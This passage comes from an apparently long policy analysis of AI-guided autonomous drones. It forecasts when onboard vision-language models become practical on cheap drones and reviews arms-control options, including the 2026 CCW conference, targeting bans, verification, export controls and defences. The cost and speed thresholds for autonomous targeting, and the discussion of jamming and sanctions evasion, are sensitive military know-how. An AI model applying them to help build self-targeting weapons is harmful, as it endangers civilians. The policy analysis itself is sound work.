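Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that cheap autonomous weapons could spread for use in indiscriminate attacks without the better software that most of the discussion above assumes they need. On a battlefield, a weapon has to tell enemies from friends, see through camouflage and decoys, and pick targets worth hitting. Those requirements keep people in control today. An attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can drop nearly all of them, and so needs much less autonomy. On this argument, ethics and better military uses for the same money hold such weapons back more than engineering problems do.

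Choussat expects cheap swarms to become universally available, and writes that whether this takes 5, 10 or 15 years matters less than whether governments have prepared. Counting from July 2026, that means 2031, 2036 or 2041. He does not calculate the three periods, and they are best read as a sign that he is confident swarms will spread but unsure when.

One reply is that an attacker with no interest in discrimination already has simpler and cheaper ways to do harm, so the weapon would have few likely buyers. Choussat partly agrees, writing that most countries have no reason to build such weapons because discrimination is useful in war, but that some might want them as a deterrent or to arm a proxy.

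Another reply, which Russell gave Crowder, is that anyone using only a few dozen drones may as well have people fly them, and that autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands. An organisation that can make tens of thousands is usually a state or has one behind it. Making a system reliable also takes repeated testing, which a small group would struggle to hide. These replies make small independent groups an unlikely source of such weapons, but they do much less to address Choussat's worry that states will mass-produce the weapons and pass them on.

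The dispute matters for dating because it separates indiscriminate weapons from selective ones. If Choussat is right, indiscriminate weapons need only threshold 1 and a factory, so the arrival of practical VLMs doesn't help predict when they become available. A VLM matters to a buyer who wants a selective weapon, whether for legal reasons or to avoid wasting drones and hitting its own troops.

Carnegie AI Safety, by contrast, expects language models on drones to return power to the United States and China, because they can give a model the most context, such as which units are where or what a building is for. In 2024, Maven, the Pentagon's system for combining battlefield data, was receiving 179 live feeds. Few other countries have a comparable system.

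Choussat thinks that great powers would gain only marginally from such drones and that weaker states would gain the most. This is compatible with Carnegie AI Safety's position, because Choussat describes a weapon that needs almost no context and Carnegie AI Safety describes one that needs a lot.

Jamming also weakens the data argument, because the same jamming that makes onboard models attractive would cut off most live feeds. Carnegie AI Safety suggests optical links as a way round this, but a drone without one has only its own cameras and whatever its operators loaded before launch. The great powers' advantage would then lie mostly in mission planning, which is still useful against a fixed target but much less so against one that moves an hour after launch. Carnegie AI Safety gives no date for any of this.

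### When a frontier model fits on a small computer

*Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* (Pateder, June 2026) forecasts when an open-weight model as good as Claude Fable 5, then at the frontier, will run on an ordinary laptop. Pateder extends the trend in leading models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index, assumes that open-weight models are about four months behind, and adds a further lag for models small enough to fit in a given amount of memory. The forecast is the date when the resulting trend line for small models reaches the level of Fable 5.

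These dates are for matching Fable 5 on benchmarks. Pateder expects similar performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months, until about 2029 or 2030. He also assumes that laptops won't improve, which he calls conservative. But his dates are for devices with a given amount of memory, and during a memory shortage a laptop that costs $1,000 today could cost more next year.

A drone is a harder case than a laptop. A $1,000 laptop typically has 16 GB of memory, twice as much as the Orin Nano. An Orin module with 16 GB costs about as much as the whole laptop, and a cheap drone would need one at a fraction of that price. A laptop user can also wait a minute while the model reasons. The index mostly measures text skills, which have improved faster than the ability to find small objects in a picture. Pateder's forecast is therefore better evidence that memory will stop being the limit than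 that a drone will get useful answers in a second.

AI Engineer (2026) reports a second forecast. Speaking at its conference, Ahmad Osman expected a model as good as GLM 5.2, a very large open-weight model, to fit on one 32 GB gaming card in roughly 18 months, or late 2027. He called this conservative. If the best open models trail the closed ones by four months, a gaming card would then be about 22 months behind the frontier. That is roughly two to four times the lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured in 2025, and neither figure includes the time needed to fit the model on a drone.

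### From a growth rate to a date

None of these forecasts gives a date for the thresholds, but it is possible to derive one from measured rates of progress:

> months needed = log₂(required gain) × doubling time

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed for the gain. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, so something that doubles every 10 months improves tenfold in 33 months. The table applies this to several rates, counting from December 2026. The accuracy rates are from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, and the laptop rate uses the chip specifications in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*.

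| What is improving | Measured gain | Doubling time | Months to a tenfold gain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per joule | 18× in 16 months | 3.8 months | 13 | January 2028 |
| Accuracy per joule, hardware only | 5.9× in 16 months | 6.2 months | 21 | September 2028 |
| Accuracy per watt | 5.3× in 24 months | 10 months | 33 | September 2029 |
| Speed of NVIDIA's small module, as NVIDIA claims | 2× in about 28 months | 28 months | 93 | September 2034 |
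| Accuracy per watt, hardware only | 1.7× in 24 months | 31 months | 104 | August 2035 |
| Memory bandwidth of the top MacBook Pro | 1.5× in 28 months | 45 months | 150 | June 2039 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, small Jetson modules at launch prices | 10% a year | 87 months | 290 | February 2051 |

The projected date for the same tenfold gain ranges from 2028 to 2051, depending on the row. Even the four rows from a single study span more than seven years.

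Part of the spread comes from whether efficiency is measured per watt or per joule. If a chip draws 10 watts and takes two seconds to answer, and its successor draws the same power but takes one second, accuracy per watt stays the same. Accuracy per joule doubles, because the answer uses 10 joules instead of 20. Hardware speed has improved more than power draw has fallen, so the gains are much larger when measured per joule.

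Models account for another part, but they can't keep contributing at the same rate. Better models can add at most another factor of 1.4 on that test, so the remaining factor of 7.1 would have to come from hardware. That would take 89 months at the hardware-only rate per watt, so the 33 months in the table is too optimistic for that metric and test. Models would have more room to improve on harder questions.

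Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend accuracy per watt for devices limited by heat and accuracy per joule for devices with a limited energy budget. A phone without a fan is limited by heat, and a palm-sized drone by energy. A mid-sized inspection drone fits neither description very well, since a small VLM uses a negligible share of its battery. The main limits for that drone are the price of the module and how many seconds the model takes to answer.

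The best metric for such a drone would be correct answers per second per dollar, measured on small modules, but nobody seems to have published a series of these measurements. Accuracy per joule is the closest substitute, because the energy and time needed for an answer rise and fall together on a given board. However, the hardware gain behind the 13-month figure comes partly from data-centre chips, so it is sensible to treat 13 months as a lower bound rather than a central estimate.

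### Illustrative dates for the thresholds

The dates below illustrate the method. They depend on assumptions that a reasonable person could change, and the ranges are not probability intervals.

Threshold 2, a VLM that runs on a drone at all, needs no further gain because researchers have already run complete VLMs on drone-class boards. The logarithm of a gain of 1 is zero, so the calculated wait is zero. Someone still has to run one in flight with the radio off and publish the result. That could happen at any time, though proof for a military drone might not appear until 2028 or later.

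Threshold 3 asks for one answer per second, at the accuracy of the best server-run model of December 2026, for a tenth of the drone's price and power. The base case assumes:

- A model with 4 billion parameters, trained further on drone images, is accurate enough. Wu and colleagues' results make this plausible but don't prove it.
- The model takes about 8.7 seconds to give a one-word answer about a small picture. This scales up the 6.5 seconds that Zhan and colleagues' timings imply for a 3-billion-parameter model.
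- The $399 Orin Nano is as fast as the more expensive board in those tests, which is generous.
- The drone costs $4,000, so that the module is a tenth of its price. A drone of that size would already pass the power test.

The required gain is therefore 8.7-fold, or 3.1 doublings. Threshold 3 arrives in December 2027 if the doubling time is 3.8 months (the accuracy-per-joule rate), in July 2029 if it is 10 months (accuracy per watt), and in March 2034 if it is 28 months (NVIDIA's claim for its next small module). If real-world performance lags benchmarks by 6 to 12 months, as Pateder expects for text models, the range becomes 2028 to 2035, with a middle estimate of about 2030.

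The formula makes it easy to vary the assumptions, because anything that doubles the required gain adds exactly one doubling time.

| Change to the base case | Fast rate | Middle rate | Slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory costs double the module's price | 4 months later | 10 months later | 28 months later |
| The drone costs $1,000, not $4,000 | 8 months later | 20 months later | 56 months later |
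| The task needs an 896-pixel image, not a 448-pixel one | 6 months later | 15 months later | 43 months later |
| The model needs 8 billion parameters | 4 months later | 10 months later | 28 months later |
| The model needs only 2 billion parameters | 4 months earlier | 10 months earlier | 28 months earlier |
| An answer every three seconds is enough | 6 months earlier | 16 months earlier | 44 months earlier |

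The drone's price affects the date most. For a $1,000 drone, which is closer to what armies buy in bulk, threshold 3 falls between 2029 and 2039, with a middle estimate around the start of 2032. Image size also matters a lot. A buyer who wants the model to find small objects, not just describe what fills the frame, probably needs the larger image and perhaps the larger model, which together add about two years at the middle rate.

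The slow rate deserves more weight than its place at the end of the range might suggest, because the fast rate implies a ninefold improvement in a year, while the only new small module with an announced date is supposed to bring a doubling. But software can produce sudden gains that hardware trends don't predict. Hashmi and colleagues cut one small model's wait on a phone by a factor of 23, with a loss of about one point of accuracy. A similar method that worked on a 4-billion-parameter model and still detected small objects would provide the whole required gain at once.

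Threshold 4 is about production and access, so the calculation starts from a number of weapons. Nobody has published a count of drones that select their own targets. If armies used about 1,000 in 2026, reaching 100,000 a year takes a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings. A fast doubling time might be 7 months, roughly the pace implied by going from the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 to the 33,000 modules Auterion planned to deliver in a year, though these are different programmes and the 33,000 is a target. At that pace, production passes 100,000 in October 2030. Doubling every year gives August 2033, and doubling every two years gives March 2040.

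The starting number affects the date as much as the pace does. If armies did use 10,000 in 2026, the dates at the two faster paces come about two and three years earlier. The other conditions of the test, 20 states and five non-state groups, make the date later. The median forecaster on Metaculus doesn't expect the first G-20 country to field such weapons until 2031, so 20 states by 2033 looks early.

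A VLM version of threshold 4 can't arrive before threshold 3. In wartime, Ukraine took about 19 months to go from demonstrating terminal guidance to using it routinely. The dates in the last row of the table are the threshold 3 dates for a $4,000 drone, plus two years for the early date, four for the middle and seven for the late.

| Threshold | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. VLM runs on a drone | Possible now | Possible now | 2028, if proof is slow to appear |
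| 3. VLM is practical on a $4,000 drone | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 3. VLM is practical on a $1,000 drone | 2029 | 2032 | 2039 |
| 4. Widespread, using detectors | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 |
| 4. Widespread, using VLMs | 2030 | 2034 | 2042 |

The two rows for threshold 4 are probably too close together. They are based on the assumption that armies will want VLMs as soon as these become practical, but an army with a cheap detector that works may see no reason to switch. The date in the last row would then be too early by an unknown amount, and the event it forecasts might never happen.

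### What would move the dates

An independent test of the Orin Nano 2, due in the first half of 2027, would be the most useful single observation. If the module runs a 4-billion-parameter VLM twice as fast as today's module, a one-word answer would take a little over four seconds, and the slow rate would seem about right. An answer in two seconds or less would support the middle or fast rate. The module's price matters just as much, because doubling the speed would improve performance per dollar at $399 or below, but a price of $800 would cancel that gain.

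Memory prices affect every row for threshold 3. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028, and if its next update moves that earlier, the dates in those rows should move earlier too.

The accuracy test to watch for is whether a small model trained on drone images can match a leading server model on photographs from a country absent from the small model's training data. If it falls well short, the base case needs a model with at least 8 billion parameters. A model with 16 billion would fill the Orin Nano's 8 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, so the cost would jump to that of a larger module.

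Civilian products may give the earliest warning. A camera, toy or inspection drone that costs a few hundred dollars and can answer typed questions offline about what it sees would show that price is no longer a barrier, even if trends had suggested a later date. Such a product would also be visible in shops, unlike a military trial.

Evidence for threshold 4 would come from contracts and recovered drones. An order for software that chooses targets would be stronger evidence than any number of orders for terminal guidance, and so would self-targeting drones recovered from a third army. Some systems are already close to self-targeting. Kokhanovskyy, the manufacturer behind the "Terminator mode" claim, is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If a government removed that requirement, the battery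 could become self-targeting in a day, and none of the rates above would have predicted the date.

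## What the dates mean for arms control

A government can remove the human from the last step of an attack within a day, but a treaty takes years to negotiate and usually another year or more to come into force. Whether there is still time for a treaty depends on what it is meant to prevent. A rule meant to prevent the first use of a self-targeting drone has a much earlier deadline than one meant to prevent mass production.

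David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, people have built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. Supporters of an early weapons ban therefore have only predictions to offer. If they wait for casualty figures, they face armies with factories, trained crews and war plans that assume they will have the weapon.

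Self-targeting drones are at an intermediate stage, with some evidence of harm and some signs of military adoption. The Zaporizhzhia strike gave campaigners a documented case with three deaths, but neither it nor the Ukrainian "Terminator mode" test shows how often such drones hit the wrong target. At least two armies have probably run trials, though no army is known to depend on the weapon yet.

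### Three earlier bans

Supporters of a treaty often cite the ban on blinding lasers. In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and by 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October the CCW's first review conference adopted a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and bans their transfer. No army had used such weapons widely by then. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) presents the protocol as a model for autonomous weapons.

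The laser ban required armies to give up only one niche weapon, though. The protocol still allows lasers for measuring range, guiding bombs and disabling optical equipment, and it does not prohibit blindness that happens as a side effect. Giving up autonomous targeting would be a much larger sacrifice, because armies would lose a way to counter jamming.

The same Vienna conference also tried to deal with landmines, but many armies relied on them, and in May 1996 the CCW agreed only on tighter restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to Ottawa that October, and 122 states signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997. Armies had been using mines for decades by then, and the wounded civilians in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan were a large part of why the campaign for a ban succeeded.

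The landmine treaty achieved a lot for a late ban. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that used to make mines have stopped. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left between December 2025 and February 2026. Members may leave a ban when they start to fear war with a neighbour that hasn't joined it.

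The clearest failure of an early ban is from 1899. At the first Hague Peace Conference, states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature", four years before the first aeroplane flight. William Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded them to limit the ban to five years because he thought balloons were too inaccurate to be useful then, but might later become precise enough to shorten battles and spare lives. When states renewed the ban in 1907, several of the main military powers stayed out. Italy dropped bombs from aircraft in Libya in 1911, and within a few years every major power was bombing from the air.

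People make Crozier's argument about autonomous weapons today, and it has some merit, since a weapon that aims better could in principle harm fewer civilians. But a ban that expires just as the weapon becomes useful restrains states only while they have nothing to gain by breaking it.

These cases suggest that timing matters less than Collingridge's account implies. The two early bans had opposite results, and the late one succeeded with most countries. The lasers and the balloons differed mainly in how useful they turned out to be. Scharre and Megan Lamberth reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which reviews historical attempts to limit weapons. They argue that states have to want a limit, which depends on how horrifying the weapon seems relative to its military value. They also argue that the limit has to be workable, with a clear line between what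 is allowed and what isn't and some way to tell whether others are complying. They think a ban on all military AI is very unlikely but that narrower agreements are possible.

### What an inspector could check

Autonomous drones do badly on the second condition. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), make a strong case for limits. They expect the weapons to spread easily because so much of the technology is software with civilian uses, and they worry that two opposing autonomous forces could react to each other and escalate a crisis faster than people could intervene. But they accept that verification is hard. The same drone can be remotely piloted or autonomous depending on its software, so an inspector learns very little by counting airframes.

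Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the difficulty of controlling a technology depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the wider economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine things closely, and if the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes commercial and military secrets unrelated to the treaty. Governments then tend to refuse the inspections that an agreement would need.

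Onboard AI seems close to the worst case for arms control. Wing's delivery drones and the Russian drones recovered in Ukraine carry computers from the same NVIDIA family. To confirm that a given drone can't select targets, an inspector would have to read its software, and an army at war would be unlikely to allow that.

Checking how someone used a weapon is more realistic than checking who possesses one. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed that armies keep sealed records of each engagement, including the data the operator saw and the operator's decision. An army would give a treaty body only a short digital fingerprint of each record at the time. If someone later alleged a violation, the army could open the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This protects secrets fairly well, but it depends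 on armies recording every engagement honestly and on the drone staying in contact or surviving long enough to report.

Investigators can also examine wreckage. In the Zaporizhzhia case they needed only seven weeks to conclude that software had picked the target, which is faster than the pessimistic literature would suggest, though it helped that they could read a detector's list of object types. A VLM directed by a written instruction might be nearly identical to the one in a civilian inspection drone, with a line of text as the only military part. Investigators' evidence will therefore probably get worse if armies move from detectors to VLMs, which is a reason to set up any system of investigation before that happens.

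### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. A group of seven states arrived wanting a draft treaty within a year, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding outcome, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026). The last row of the table gives the result reported by Jurist.

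| Proposal | Aim | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | A binding protocol | 25 days of negotiation in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the responsible committee | A binding protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 |
| UK, Germany and France | An instrument that may or may not be binding | Not reported |
| United States | A non-binding agreement | Five years |
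| **Adopted text** | An instrument that may or may not be binding | 2027 and 2028 |

The adopted text gives the CCW's group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. States will not decide whether it becomes a protocol or a non-binding framework until the experts have finished drafting.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got weaker over the last night. Løvold's newsletter favours a treaty, but its account of the wording is specific. On Friday afternoon states were discussing a "framework protocol". This became a protocol, then an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected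 to all of those words, and by half past three they were gone. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, a weaker claim, since a government open to a treaty could easily settle for less. In a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October, 163 countries voted for the CCW to move to negotiations, while the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. That resolution called only for "an instrument", which is probably part of why so many governments could support it.

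China was not among the five, but its position is less helpful to a treaty than that suggests. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, it was willing to restrict only weapons that cannot be stopped once launched and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any real weapon would meet both conditions, and the Zaporizhzhia drone, which followed a fixed list, certainly wouldn't.

The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Swiss argue that a treaty mandate was never available because the CCW works by consensus, and that after more than ten years of discussion the experts now have to produce a text.

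The Swiss are right that a draft is more useful than another round of discussion, if only because it makes governments state what they object to. But under the mandate, states will elaborate the instrument "by consensus", so the United States and Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028 as they blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026. The CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars.

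### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. On this view, whoever sent a drone at a petrol station in a city is responsible for the attack, whether a pilot or a program picked the propane tank. A government that ignores the present rules would presumably ignore new ones too.

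The ICRC says that humanitarian law doesn't sufficiently address the risks of autonomous weapons. Existing rules require a person to judge each particular attack. A commander who launches a drone that will choose its own target twenty minutes later doesn't know exactly what it will hit or who will be nearby. The commander might still be able to make a lawful judgement if the area is small, the flight is short and civilians left long before. There are no settled limits on area or flight time, and two careful armies could set different ones.

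Which side is right depends largely on whether the main problem is ambiguity or defiance. The "Terminator mode" test looks more like ambiguity. Ukrainian forces reportedly sent the drones to a stretch of the front where they may have been confident that only soldiers remained, and a written rule might have told them whether that confidence was enough. The Zaporizhzhia strike looks more like defiance, and no wording agreed in Geneva would have saved the three people it killed. A specific rule can still be useful against a defiant government, because proving that software chose the target is easier than proving what a commander intended. States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 even though general law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

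### The diplomatic calendar and the thresholds

In the best case for treaty supporters, the CCW would adopt a binding protocol in November 2028. The landmine treaty came into force about 17 months after states agreed on its text, and the laser protocol took about 33 months. At those speeds, the new protocol would come into force between spring 2030 and autumn 2031.

States could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. They did this for landmines, and for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to agree on a ban in 2006. The landmine treaty entered into force 29 months after the first Ottawa meeting, and the cluster munitions treaty did so 41 months after its first conference.

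| Route | Binding rules in force |
|---|---|
| Outside the CCW, starting in January 2027 | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
| CCW protocol adopted in November 2028 | Spring 2030 to autumn 2031 |
| Outside the CCW, starting in January 2029 after the CCW fails | Mid-2031 to mid-2032 |

Leaving the CCW now would save roughly a year compared with a CCW process that succeeds and two years compared with one that fails, but it almost certainly means a treaty without the United States and Russia. Given how the November conference went, failure in 2028 seems more likely than success, so treaty supporters who care mostly about speed have a good case for starting now. Those who care mostly about binding the armies that are testing these weapons have a reason to stay, though not much hope of success.

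In all three cases, the first two thresholds come too early for the treaty to prevent them. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, a detector has already chosen a target in war, so it is too late for a rule to prevent first use. A rule also cannot stop VLMs from running on drone-class computers, because researchers have already run them there and anyone can download the models.

A treaty has little time left to take effect before VLMs become practical on a $4,000 drone. The middle estimate for that is around 2030, when a CCW protocol might just be coming into force, and the early estimate is 2028, when the experts will still be drafting it. A treaty could still come into force before mass production, for which the middle estimates are 2033 for drones with detectors and 2034 for drones with VLMs. But on the slowest route in the table, it could come into force as late as mid-2032, only a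 year or two earlier. If both types are mass-produced by 2030, the early estimate, a treaty would come into force at about the same time.

The United States proposed five years of talks, which would have run until about the end of 2031. They would have taken up most of the time remaining in the middle case, and the result would have been non-binding.

These dates somewhat understate how early a treaty can have an effect, because governments often change their behaviour before a treaty binds them. The United States cancelled a laser weapon programme in 1995, the year states adopted the protocol on blinding lasers, but didn't ratify the protocol until 2009. If most states accept a text in 2028, governments that want to be seen to comply could therefore start to change their behaviour well before 2030.

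### Banning weapons that target people

The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and criticised the November mandate for delaying one.

Such a ban would draw the clear line that Scharre and Lamberth look for. The landmine treaty drew a similar line by banning mines that people set off but not anti-vehicle mines. The ban would let armies keep autonomous systems that shoot down drones and missiles, the systems they would be least willing to give up.

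A ban on weapons that target people would cover the "Terminator mode" test, in which the drones reportedly hit soldiers. It might not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was probably aiming at a propane tank. Because weapons aimed at other things can also kill people, the ban would need to come with limits on where armies can use them.

The military value of anti-personnel drones is the biggest obstacle to arms control. Small drones cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, and many of their targets are infantry on foot. In military value, anti-personnel drones are much closer to landmines than to blinding lasers, so the more realistic hope is a treaty that most countries join without the heaviest users.

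Timing affects this option technically as well as politically. For weapons that use a detector, the ban could cover any with "person" on the list of objects to detect. A VLM has no such list, so the ban would have to apply to the instruction an operator types. The ban is therefore easier to write and enforce while armies still use detectors.

### Requiring human control

A rule on human control would govern how armies use the technology, whoever has it, so its supporters can reasonably say that it would still work after the technology has spread. Poison gas is their best example. States banned its use in war in 1925, after both sides had used it heavily in the First World War. Many countries kept large stocks, yet the main powers in Europe didn't use gas against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the law to prevent its use, but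 the ban made clear what would count as a violation.

An arms control rule can fail without any new technology, as a 1930 treaty rule on submarines did when obeying it in wartime meant losing submarines. The rule required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew in a safe place before sinking the ship. To do that, a submarine usually had to surface, where it was slow and easy to hit. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

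Whether armies keep human control of drones may depend on jamming. If an army can keep a link to its drones, it can easily follow a rule that a person must approve each target. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has seen a target, obeying the rule means losing the drone without hitting anything, and the rule starts to resemble the one for submarines. Ukrainian officials are already discussing looser rules with manufacturers. Cheaper fibre-optic cable or better jam-resistant links might therefore do more to preserve human control than a more strongly worded rule.

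The statements from Washington and Beijing in November are much weaker than a rule of this kind. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, after the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account used the phrase "always under human control", which had also appeared in coverage of the leaders' September talks, such as Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

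*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Taken literally, Bessent's wording would allow almost everything that worries the ICRC. One drone attacking one petrol station is hardly a "major military action", and the person who launched it would count as human involvement. The agreement seems to be aimed at AI systems that might start a war, a real but different danger. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

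The statement still helps treaty supporters in one way. A government that says publicly that humans should always be involved will find it a bit harder, though not impossible, to argue in 2028 that a rule requiring their involvement is unnecessary. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

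### Export controls on modules

Export controls don't require a treaty or the target country's agreement. A few companies make most of the capable small computers, so in principle a few governments could keep these computers from an adversary.

The evidence from Russia is discouraging. Ruberry notes that the NVIDIA computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is available through resale markets, and takes this as a sign of how hard it is to deny technology to an adversary. Such modules are small and fairly cheap, and have thousands of legitimate buyers in robotics. Large data-centre chips are easier to control, because each one is expensive and useful mainly in large installations.

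Wider trade data suggest that export controls raise Russia's costs more than they reduce its imports. The Kyiv School of Economics found in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia's imports of the most critical "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their pre-sanctions level. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised prices for controlled goods sold to Russia by 87% since 2021, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere.

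The method used for the threshold dates can also convert that price increase into a delay. An 87% higher price is about 0.9 of a doubling, which would push back the date when a VLM becomes practical on a cheap drone by about three months at the fast rate of progress, nine at the middle rate and 25 at the slow rate. So export controls are most useful if hardware improves slowly, which is also when there is the most time for other measures.

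The estimate assumes that the buyer cares about price. An army that pays a third of a drone's price for its guidance module evidently doesn't care much, so the true delay is probably shorter. Buyers can also turn to Chinese-made boards, over which the United States has little control. It is mostly too late for export controls to limit drones that use detectors, because modest, widely available chips are enough. Controls on the newest modules might still slow the use of VLMs for a while, but they would also make those modules harder to get for the inspection firms, universities and delivery companies that buy most of them.

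### Limits on open-weight models

Restricting the models instead would come too late for those that already exist. The 4-billion-parameter model that beat a leading server model on drone photographs was an open-weight model given extra training, and a government can't recall copies that people already have.

Limits on future model releases could still matter, because better small models account for much of the expected progress. If small models stopped improving today and only hardware got better, at the per-watt rate Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured, the middle estimate for a practical VLM on a $4,000 drone would move from mid-2029 to about the start of 2035. That delay is an upper limit on what restrictions could achieve, because developers would still find ways to make existing models faster and armies could train their own.

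No government seems close to restricting open-weight models. The United States proposed in January 2025 to control exports of the most advanced models, but it exempted open-weight ones and withdrew the whole rule that May. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so an American limit would mostly lead users to switch to Chinese ones. Limits would also seriously disrupt civilian uses, since the same models read road signs and look for cracked insulators. Restricting them is therefore probably the weakest of the options.

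### Limits on production

A treaty could instead limit mass production, as Russell wanted. Mass production is the only threshold that clearly hasn't been crossed yet, and large factories are easier to see than software.

It is hard to decide which drones a treaty should count. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, which inspectors could count by sight. A limit on self-targeting drones would be harder to check because they look exactly like piloted ones, and a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous. A limit on all armed drones would be much easier to check, but neither Russia nor Ukraine, which depends on drones for its survival, would accept it.

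Timing also counts against production limits because the factories for the drones already exist and only the software is missing. An army may therefore be able to cross the production threshold without doing anything as visible as building a new plant. It could go from a thousand self-targeting drones to a hundred thousand by installing new software on drones it had already planned to buy. Limits might work better on the countries and companies that export the drones, because others can sometimes detect a sale to a foreign army or an armed group. The laser protocol included a ban on transfers for a similar reason.

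### Defences

Defences depend least on diplomacy, because a government can build them without anyone's consent and improve them as it learns about the threat. They also work against the actors that treaties handle worst, such as armed groups and governments that don't sign. Choussat's advice that governments should prepare for cheap swarms, regardless of when they arrive, applies most naturally to defences.

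Jamming has been one of the main defences against cheap drones, but onboard targeting defeats it. A city that relies on jammers has to replace them with something that physically stops the drone, such as nets, guns or interceptor drones, before the attacks become common. In Zaporizhzhia, about two months passed between the first reported AI-guided flights and the strike on the petrol station.

Defences also make some of the other options harder. A swarm may arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot against it, so governments that fear swarms will want interceptors that choose their own targets. Most treaty proposals would allow this, as long as the interceptors attack only machines. But an army that has learned to trust software against drones has the operators, computers and experience to use it against vehicles and people. If states want to allow the first use and forbid the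 second, it will be easiest to write that rule before the interceptors enter service, and several are already in testing.
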